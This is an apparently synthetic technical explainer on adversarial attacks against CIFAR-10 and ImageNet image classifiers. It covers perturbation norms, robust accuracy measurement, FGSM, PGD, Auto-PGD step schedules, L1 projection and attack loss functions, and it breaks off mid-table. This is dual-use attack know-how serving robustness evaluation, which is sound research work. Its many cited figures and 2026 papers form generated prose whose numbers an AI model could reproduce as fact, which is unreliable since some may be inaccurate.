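# Adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers: how they search and how their success is measured

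## What an attack searches for and what its result means

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier label it wrongly. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and a person usually still sees the same object in it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. The problem is older than deep learning. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace it to spam filtering, where senders altered their messages until the filter let them through.

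People run such attacks for security reasons and to measure robustness. An attack is the usual way to find out whether a classifier designed to withstand small changes does so.

### Two ways to write the search

A classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. It computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Converting the logits to probabilities preserves their order, so it doesn't change the prediction. The attacker takes an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class y and adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes of the same length as x. The attack succeeds if the logit of some wrong class exceeds the logit of y at x + δ.

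One form of the search fixes a perturbation limit ε in advance. All images within distance ε of the original make up the norm ball, and the attacker looks for an error anywhere inside it. Misclassification is a poor thing to search for directly, because it is a yes-or-no matter: over most of the ball the answer stays the same in every direction, so its gradient is zero and points nowhere. The attacker therefore maximises a smoother stand-in, the attack loss, which rises as the image approaches an error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem in this form:

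maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

Here f(x + δ) denotes the logits and ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation. A simple choice of L is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The second constraint ensures that x + δ is a valid image.

The other form has no ε. It asks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all:

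minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) giving a wrong class and every value of x + δ in [0, 1]

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as this smallest size, but without the constraint on pixel values. An attack that searches for the smallest size is called a minimum-norm attack. Both forms of attack have a targeted version, in which only one chosen wrong class counts as success.

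If the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on an image has size 0.7, no perturbation within ε = 0.5 fools it on that image, but some perturbation within ε = 1 does. An exact solution to the smallest-perturbation problem would therefore also solve the fixed-limit problem for every ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to plot, for each ε, the share of images whose distance to an error is greater than ε. A search with a fixed limit yields only one point on that curve, but it can use all its computation there. Neither problem has a practical exact solution for deep networks, so every algorithm for them is an approximation.

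### The datasets, the norms and the usual limits

CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its test set has 10,000 images, each a list of 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that classifiers use has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 photographs, which serves as the test set. Many models resize and crop the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. It is rarely feasible to run an attack that needs a lot of computation on all 50,000. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses a fixed random subset of 5,000.

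What counts as a small change depends on the norm, the rule for boiling thousands of changes down to one size.

| Norm | What it measures | Usual limit, CIFAR-10 | Usual limit, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any single value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 | ordinary Euclidean length | 0.5 | 3 |
| L1 | the sum of all absolute changes | 12 | 40 |
| L0 | how many values change, by any amount | none established | none established |

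The L∞ limits and the L2 limit for CIFAR-10 come from RobustBench; Scionis and colleagues use the same ones and add the rest. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. An L∞ attack may change every value in the image by up to that much. An L0 attack may change a few values by any amount, even from black to white, but must leave the others alone. (Some L0 attacks count pixels rather than single values, so a limit of 100 can mean 100 pixels or 100 values.) L1 also favours changes concentrated in a few places, while L2 permits either a faint change everywhere or a stronger one in a small region.

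Limits under different norms allow different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. A perturbation at that L2 limit changes each value by only about 2.3 brightness steps if it is spread evenly, but it can also change a single value by half the full range, which the L∞ limit forbids. A model can therefore do well under one norm and badly under another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

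Croce and colleagues apply the same L∞ limit of 4/255 to ImageNet models of every input resolution, reasoning that the limit applies to each value separately. This reasoning fails for L2, because a perturbation that changes each value by a fixed amount has a larger L2 norm when the input has more values.

All these limits are conventions. They are meant to prevent any permitted change from altering what the image shows, so that any change of label is the classifier's mistake. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker outside the laboratory need not keep changes within a norm ball.

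### How far away is the nearest error?

There is one kind of classifier for which the minimum-norm problem has an exact answer on paper, and it explains much of how the attacks on deep networks work. In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Take the correct class y and one wrong class j. Let m be the logit gap, f_y(x) − f_j(x), which is positive as long as the classifier is right. Let g be the gradient of f_j minus the gradient of f_y; for a linear classifier this is just the difference between the two lists of weights, the same at every image. After a perturbation δ the gap is

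m − g·δ

where g·δ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. To reach the boundary between the two classes the attacker needs g·δ = m. How small can δ be? Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖′ × ‖δ‖

Here ‖·‖′ is the dual norm of the one that measures δ. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, the dual of L∞ is L1, and the dual of L1 is L∞. Putting m in place of g·δ and dividing gives

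smallest ‖δ‖ = m / ‖g‖′

The formula is an equality because some δ always attains the bound. When there are several wrong classes, the attacker computes this distance for each and takes the smallest. Hein and Andriushchenko derive the formula for any such norm, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it as the basic step of their attack.

Suppose an image has only two values, g = (3, 4), and the gap is 10.

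- In L2, the dual norm of g is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. The perturbation is (1.2, 1.6), which points along g.
- In L∞, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 10/7, about 1.43. Both values move by the full 1.43.
- In L1, the dual norm is the larger entry, 4, and the distance is 2.5. The whole change goes into the second value, where each unit buys the most.

All three perturbations close the same gap of 10. (They would also push any real pixel out of its range; the example leaves that constraint aside, and with it the distance can only grow.)

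Under the L∞ norm, changes too faint to see can be enough because many small effects add up. The dual norm sums the gradient's magnitude over every value in the image. If a CIFAR-10 classifier has a gradient difference of just 0.1 in each of its 3,072 input values, the sum is 307.2. A gap of 10 then closes when each value changes by 10/307.2, or about 0.033, which is 8.3 brightness steps.

By this formula, a class with a lower logit than the runner-up can be easier to reach. In L2, a class with a logit gap of 6 and a gradient difference of length 2 is at distance 3, while a class with a gap of 10 and a gradient difference of length 5 is at distance 2.

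In a deep network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the formula gives only an estimate that gets worse with distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recompute the estimate after each step of their attack, but they note that this method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Hein and Andriushchenko instead divide the gap by the largest gradient difference anywhere in a ball around the image, which gives a distance within which no error can exist. This guarantee is conservative because the largest gradient may lie in a direction that no attack would take.

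For networks made of linear pieces, the problem can in principle be solved exactly. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) solves it inside one linear region at a time, and the smallest result over all regions would be the true answer. But the paper notes that there are far too many regions to search them all.

### What the attacker can see

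The calculation above assumed that the attacker has the gradient, which depends on their access to the model. Brendel and colleagues sort attacks into four levels by the information they use, and the survey in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same four.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and the workings of any defence, and can compute gradients. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slope of the attack loss with respect to each of the 150,528 input values of an ImageNet image.

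An attacker who sees only class scores (logits or probabilities) has to estimate that slope from queries, each of which requests the model's output on one image. The simplest method changes each of the image's values slightly, one at a time, and measures how the scores change. At that image size, this takes 150,529 queries for a single gradient, so practical score-based attacks have to use fewer.

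Some systems return only the predicted label. A small change to the input usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns something only near a decision boundary, where the label flips. Brendel and colleagues consider label-only access the most realistic case for deployed systems, which rarely reveal their scores.

The last possibility is to attack a substitute model that the attacker owns, since the resulting adversarial examples often fool the real target too. The attacker needs no gradients or scores from the target, but the substitute must resemble the target closely enough, and training one generally takes data similar to the target's training data.

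Someone testing their own model has full access to it and should normally use that access. Black-box attacks are still useful in such a test, because some defences make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking), and a search that doesn't use gradients can still find those examples.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a model at a given norm and ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations. If it finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can verify this by checking the size of the change and running the model once. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed one. Images whose adversarial examples were missed are counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy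 can be higher than the true value but never lower.

Checking every perturbation is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy in a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Certified methods give a lower bound by counting only images for which they can prove that no adversarial example exists. The true robust accuracy lies between this bound and the accuracy measured under attack, but the bound is often so low that RobustBench leaves it out.

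The upper bound on robust accuracy can be much looser for one model than for another, and adding more searches to those already run can only lower it. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% on the same model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. When they repeated one of the four from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. For the model at the top of their CIFAR-10 list, a further attack lowered the figure only from 66.58% to 66.56%. This suggests that the bound is tight but doesn't prove it, because both evaluations could miss the same adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

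### Which models can tell attacks apart

Lower accuracy under attack means a better search, but it can't rank attacks on undefended models when attacks of very different strength all reduce it to zero. Croce and colleagues list an undefended network that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% under attack at the L∞ limit of 8/255. *OTI* (2026), a paper on how easily individual images can be attacked, describes white-box attacks as "nearly perfect", and against such models they are. A success rate of 100% on an undefended model is therefore no evidence that a new attack is strong.

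The minimum-norm form does somewhat better here because it compares perturbation sizes. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 12% for a method that takes a single gradient step. But a slower optimisation method averaged 2.4%, so the two stronger searches were nearly level even by this measure.

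Comparing strong attacks requires models that can resist attack. The main way to get such models is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. In 2020, Croce and Hein counted it among the few defences that nobody had defeated. The best entries on RobustBench at its launch were variants of adversarial training.

Croce and colleagues recommend comparing attacks across many defended models rather than on just one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that researchers have often attacked, they found that the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, and they warn that attacks may by now be overfitted to that network.

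### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Papers report the outcome of an attack as robust accuracy or attack success rate, two measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 600 after it. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly, which is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model then misclassifies. The 100 images that the model already got wrong are not attacked, so the rate is 300 out of 900, or 33.3%.

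Attack success rate and robust accuracy do not add up to 100%, and they can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model gets 700 images right before the attack and 560 after. The attack succeeded on 140 of 700, or 20%, compared with 33.3% for the first model, so the second model looks more robust. But its robust accuracy is 56%, which is worse than the first model's 60%. The success rate leaves out the 300 images that the second model misclassified before the attack. Robust accuracy equals the accuracy before the attack times one minus the success rate, which for the first model is 0.9 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.6. Some papers divide the number of successes by all test images instead, which would turn the first model's 33.3% into 30%, so rates from two sources are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

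## Gradient search with a fixed perturbation limit

When the attacker has the model's weights and a fixed ε, the natural way to search is to follow the gradient of the attack loss to increase it while staying inside the norm ball. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which most classifiers also minimise in training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The methods below increase other attack losses in the same way.

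### The fast gradient sign method

For a small perturbation δ the loss rises by about g·δ, where g now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. As with the linear classifier, the best L∞ perturbation moves every value by the full limit, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε × sign(g)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward and one backward pass. Under an L2 limit, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along g itself. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes this L2 version.

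For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM also worked on deep networks, making a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1. Those images were rescaled, so this limit isn't comparable with 8/255. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because its expected dot product with any fixed gradient is zero.

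Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing where a network's output bends along a straight line through an image, and found significantly more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The linear estimate is therefore less reliable in the FGSM direction than in most others, and a full-length step can easily overshoot.

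Some early ImageNet figures fit this. The 2018 survey cites top-1 error rates of about 63% to 69% under FGSM for perturbation limits between 2 and 32 brightness steps. The largest limit is sixteen times the smallest and allows every perturbation that the smallest does, yet error was at most six percentage points higher.

Another reason FGSM is a poor test of a defence is that a network trained on FGSM examples with a large ε can learn to recognise that narrow set of perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that such networks had no robustness against a search with several steps.

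### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack. (The attacker is climbing, so "ascent" would be the better word; the name comes from minimising the negative loss.) Under L∞ each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient at the current image, with one forward and one backward pass.
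2. Move every value by the step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
3. If a value is now more than ε away from its original, bring it back to exactly ε away.
4. If a value is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.

The third operation, projection, replaces the image with the nearest one inside the ball. Under L2, the attacker moves a distance α along the gradient, and the projection then shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. Clipping to the valid pixel range never moves a value further from its original, so the result stays inside the ball.

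For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2, both in brightness steps of 1/255. The table shows three single values over six iterations in which the gradient stays positive.

| Iteration | Original 100, start at 100 | Original 100, start at 97 | Original 251, start at 251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 251 |
| 1 | 102 | 99 | 253 |
| 2 | 104 | 101 | 255 |
| 3 | 106 | 103 | 255 |
| 4 | 108 | 105 | 255 |
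| 5 | 108 | 107 | 255 |
| 6 | 108 | 108 | 255 |

In the first column, the value reaches the limit after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. The second value starts three steps below its original, and the projection first changes it at the sixth iteration. For the bright value in the last column, the pixel range is the tighter limit and applies from the third iteration. If the gradient turned negative at iteration 7, the first value would drop back to 106.

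Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by at most 14, so a value that starts at the bottom of its allowed range, which is 16 wide, can't reach the top in seven steps but can in twenty.

### Random starts and restarts

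The search in the table's second column began away from the original image because PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball. The gradient at the clean image may be uninformative or point towards a poor local maximum, and a random start makes the search less dependent on it. An attacker can also repeat the search from several random points. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it, so images already broken need no further runs.

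Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended at different places, with angles close to 90 degrees between the final perturbations, but the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

Runs that end with similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the classifier if those losses are close to the value at which the label flips. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 restarts of the same run reduced it to 90.4%. A single run of 100 steps reduced it to 91.8%. The restarts therefore found more adversarial examples than the longer run, but took eight times as many steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary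 Attack* (2019) also notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

### What goes wrong with a fixed step size

If the loss is highest when a pixel value is 5 brightness steps above its original, an attack that starts from the original with α = 2 moves the value to 2, 4 and then 6 steps above it. The gradient then changes sign, and the value alternates between 4 and 6 until the attack ends. The steps don't get shorter near a maximum because the sign update discards the size of the gradient. A smaller α would land closer to the maximum but explore less of the ball in the same number of iterations. Thousands of values alternate like this at once, and each one changes the gradient of the others.

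Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step size doesn't guarantee convergence, even for convex problems. They also found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that small steps don't give better final results. An attack reported as "PGD with 1,000 steps" is therefore not necessarily stronger than one with 100.

No single step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran plain PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of published defences. On a CIFAR-10 model by Shafahi and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.45%, 45.60% and 48.83% respectively, so the shortest step gave the strongest attack. On a model by Mustafa and colleagues, it was 17.04%, 13.79% and 4.39%, so the longest step did. Choosing ε/10 based on the first model would have overstated the second model's robustness almost fourfold.

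### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to address these problems. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack starts with very long steps to explore the perturbation ball, then shortens them when progress stalls.

The first step size η is 2ε, the full width of the ball. From the second iteration on, each update has two parts. The first is an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point z:

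z = P(x_k + η × direction)

P denotes the projection onto the ball and the valid pixel range. The direction is the sign of the gradient under L∞, and the gradient divided by its length under L2. The attack then goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move:

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}))

The quarter of the previous move that APGD carries over is its momentum term. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which uses APGD as part of AutoAttack, explains that momentum smooths the path while the steps are still large. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, a value moved from 0 to +8 in the first iteration, and the gradient then turns negative. Plain PGD with a step of 16 would send the value to −8, the opposite end of its range. APGD computes the same point, z = −8, but moves the value by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, so it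 ends at −2. Values can therefore settle inside the range even though the first steps are long enough to cross it.

At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve η. It does so if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

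The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls back on the fourth, exactly 75% of the steps are improvements, so the first condition never applies even though the search makes no overall progress. The second condition makes an exception for a recent halving, so the new step size stays in place for at least one more period if enough of its steps increase the loss.

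Each time APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss found so far. Shorter steps make the search more local, so it should continue around the best point rather than the latest one. APGD also outputs the highest-loss point from the whole run instead of the last one.

The checkpoints are fractions p of the total number of iterations. The first is at p₁ = 0.22, and each later period is 0.03 shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 0.06:

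p_{j+1} = p_j + max(p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06), with p₀ = 0

The periods are therefore 0.22, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, and 0.06 after that. Their running totals are 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99. With 100 iterations, the attack checks its progress at the following points. The last column assumes ε = 8/255 and a halving at every check.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Improvements needed to avoid the first condition | Step size afterwards, in 255ths |
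|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

Even in this fastest schedule, the step size that Mądry and colleagues used throughout appears only after iteration 57. The schedule also scales with the planned number of iterations. A run of 1,000 keeps its first step size for 220 iterations, so after 100 iterations its loss is usually lower than that of a run planned for 100. Croce and Hein observed that when they planned more iterations, the loss rose more slowly but ended higher. Planning a short APGD run is therefore a better way to save computation than stopping a long one early.

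### How much the automatic step size gained

In 2020 Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with the three step sizes given above. They used 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six versions on 30 models and tied it on two. This comparison favors PGD, because the best version differs from model to model and a user would have to run all six to find it. The version that was most often the best of the six, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for APGD.

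APGD has the practical advantage of needing no tuning, but on most adversarially trained models it was only slightly stronger than PGD. It reduced the accuracy of the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.56%, compared with 44.81% for the best PGD version. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the accuracies were 30.9% and 31.4%, a difference of five images in the 1,000 tested. These results fit the conjecture that PGD's maxima are hard to improve on, at least for ordinary adversarial training and this loss.

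The best PGD version did better than APGD on eleven models, by less than 0.1 percentage points on five of them and by 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six. On all six, the best version was plain PGD with the step of 2ε. A step of that size sends each value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, so the search jumps between corners of the ball. Croce and Hein think that these defences deform the loss so badly that climbing it gradually doesn't work, and that jumping around with some guidance from the gradient works better. APGD starts with the same step size, but its momentum rule averages the jumps and its checkpoints shorten them.

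PGD can outperform APGD and still be far from the worst case. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu, the best PGD version reduced robust accuracy to 62.52% and APGD reduced it to 69.36%, while the full AutoAttack combination reduced it to 36.45%. If robust accuracy differs by several points between step sizes, both figures may be far too high.

APGD succeeded slightly more often than PGD when Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. One 500-step run of PGD had a success rate of 56.55%, and ten 50-step runs of APGD had a success rate of 57.28%. APGD broke 0.73% of the dataset that PGD missed, and the reverse was true for less than 0.03%. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD as its default attack for comparing training methods, then checks the results with AutoAttack and longer PGD runs.

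### Why L1 needs a different step and projection

Under the linear estimate alone, the best L1 perturbation changes only the value with the largest gradient entry, as in the earlier two-value example. But a pixel value can change by at most 1, so a perturbation that uses the full CIFAR-10 limit of 12 must change at least 12 values. If every value starts at mid-grey, each can change by at most 0.5, so the perturbation must change at least 24 values.

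To find the best step on the linear estimate within the pixel range, an attack can sort the values by the size of their gradient entries, largest first. It then pushes each value in turn to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its gradient entry, until the changes add up to ε. The result is sparse, but how sparse depends on the image as well as on ε.

Projection must keep the perturbation within ε and each pixel value between 0 and 1. Under L∞, both limits apply to each value separately, so applying one after the other gives the nearest permitted image. Under L1, applying them in sequence can leave most of the perturbation limit unused. Suppose an image has two values, 0.9 and 0.5, ε is 0.6, and a step has produced the changes (1.0, 0.4). The nearest point in the L1 ball has changes (0.6, 0). This would raise the first value to 1.5, so clipping cuts its change to 0.1. The final perturbation is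 (0.1, 0), which leaves five sixths of the limit unused. The nearest point that satisfies both limits has changes (0.1, 0.4), with an L1 size of 0.5.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD were suboptimal because they ignored the intersection of the L1 ball and the pixel range. They showed that projecting onto this intersection exactly is computationally feasible, and their L1-APGD does so while adapting its search as it runs. The attack works well even with few iterations. Using it, they found that earlier papers had overestimated the L1 robustness of their models.

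### Later optimisers

A different way to stay in the ball is never to leave it. The Frank-Wolfe method finds the point v in the ball where the linear estimate of the loss is highest, and moves part of the way there:

δ_{k+1} = (1 − γ) δ_k + γ v

Frank-Wolfe needs no projection, because any point between two points in the ball is also in the ball. The fraction γ is usually 2/(k + 2) at iteration k. Under L∞, the point v is ε × sign(g), a corner of the ball. APGD's opening phase is similar, since a step of 2ε followed by the projection lands on the same corner, and the update moves three quarters of the way towards it before adding the momentum. Any advantage of Frank-Wolfe over PGD under L∞ therefore may not carry over to APGD.

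Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared several versions of the Frank-Wolfe method with FGSM and PGD, but not APGD. They attacked a logistic regression on MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer. They don't mention adversarial training for any of these models. On CIFAR-10, their result tables cover L1 limits of at most 64/255, about 1/48 of the usual 12. At 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps reduced the ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%, and ten PGD steps reduced it to 94.19%.

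Frank-Wolfe therefore beat PGD there, but PGD was a weak baseline. Its perturbations changed 2,957 of the 3,072 values on average, although L1 favours sparse changes, while the Frank-Wolfe ones changed fewer than three. The apparent gain on the vision transformer is also doubtful, because the four accuracies given for ten Frank-Wolfe steps are identical to those of the ResNet-56, which suggests a copying error. Five steps lowered the transformer's accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. At an L1 limit of 12, the method's point v would put the entire ε into one value, far outside the pixel range, so the attacker would have to use the sorted step described above instead. The study's results don't justify replacing APGD or L1-APGD with Frank-Wolfe.

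Conjugate-gradient attacks change the direction of each step to avoid zigzagging where the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Auto Conjugate Gradient adds a share of the previous search direction to the new gradient. It computes that share from how the gradient has changed, whereas APGD's momentum always carries over a quarter of the previous step.

Liu and colleagues' attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), returns to fixed steps of 2/255 and instead changes the loss during the search. It divides 500 iterations into four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, and the later stages raise the probability of the strongest wrong class. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. On the adversarially trained network mentioned above, SDM had a success rate of 58.79%, compared with 57.28% for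 APGD.

Liu and colleagues claim that their attack did best at every perturbation limit they tested, but their CIFAR-10 figures put APGD slightly ahead from 16/255 upwards, for example by 92.93% to 92.63%. At those limits, both attacks succeed on nearly every image. They also report that APGD does badly with 20 iterations or fewer. However, they split the 20 iterations into five restarts of four steps, which leaves too few steps for the long exploration that APGD depends on, so the result is weak evidence of how APGD performs in a single run of 20.

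The comparison also helps separate the effects of the step-size rule and the loss. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images and APGD on 49.37%. A search using an older loss by Carlini and Wagner, under the same perturbation limit and also run for 500 iterations, reached 53.70%, close to SDM's 54.43%. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss was therefore enough to gain most of SDM's lead on this network, without SDM's schedule. On the network with standard adversarial training, the search with the Carlini and Wagner loss did no better than PGD, succeeding on 56.28% of images compared with 56.55%.

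## Choosing the loss function and the target class

Every attack in the previous section maximizes a surrogate loss in place of misclassification itself, and the choice of loss can matter more than the step-size rule. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with two other losses in their comparison on 43 models, average robust accuracy under APGD fell from 54.00% to 49.46% with one and 48.53% with the other. Changing the loss thus lowered robust accuracy by about five percentage points, while replacing well-tuned PGD with APGD had lowered it by less than one. The difference can be far larger on a single model. For one CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with another loss aimed at chosen wrong classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes overestimated robustness as a known pitfall of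 using surrogate losses in attacks.

### Four losses and their gradients

Let z_i be the logit of class i and p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j) its probability, where the sum runs over all classes. The correct class is y, and s is the wrong class with the largest logit. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the pixel values.

**Cross-entropy** is −log p_y. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over the wrong classes

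A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises all the wrong ones, each in proportion to its probability. But an error requires only one wrong class to overtake the correct one, so cross-entropy can be high where the classifier is still right. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each. The classifier is right and the loss is 0.92. If the probabilities are instead 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 and 0.05 for the others, the classifier is wrong but the loss is 0.80. Liu and colleagues call images like the first "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and attribute them to the objective. An attack that keeps only its highest-loss image can therefore discard a misclassified one, so it should also save any misclassified image it finds.

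**The logit margin**, z_s − z_y, is the simple attack loss from the first section. It is often called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. The loss and its gradient, ∇z_s − ∇z_y, involve only classes s and y.

**The difference of logits ratio (DLR)**, which Croce and Hein proposed, divides the margin by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = (z_s − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

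The numbers in brackets give the rank of a logit. As long as the classifier is right, z_(1) is z_y and the value lies between −1 and 0. The gradient is then

[(z_y − z_(3)) ∇z_s − (z_s − z_(3)) ∇z_y − (z_y − z_s) ∇z_(3)] / (z_y − z_(3))²

This raises the score of the strongest wrong class and lowers the score of the correct one. It also lowers the score of the third class, which does not by itself bring the image closer to being misclassified.

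The targeted form for a chosen class t is

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because, with the original one, the numerator would be the negative of the denominator when the target is the third-ranked class. The loss would then be useless because it would stay at −1 wherever the attack moved.

**The probability margin** is p_s − p_y. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced it as the loss for a new attack. Its gradient is

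p_s ∇z_s − p_y ∇z_y + (p_y − p_s) Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all classes

Xie and colleagues show that the gradient of p_s − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_s that of the strongest wrong class, equals p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy plus p_s times the gradient of log p_s. Following this gradient therefore combines a step away from the correct class with a step towards the strongest wrong one.

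The table gives the four losses for the logits (6, 4, 1), where the first class is correct. The weights show how much each logit's gradient contributes to the gradient of the loss.

| Loss | Value | Weights on the three logit gradients | After multiplying all logits by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | −0.124, 0.118, 0.006 | gradient vanishes |
| Logit margin | −2 | −1, 1, 0 | gradient 100 times as large |
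| DLR | −0.4 | −0.12, 0.20, −0.08 | value and gradient unchanged |
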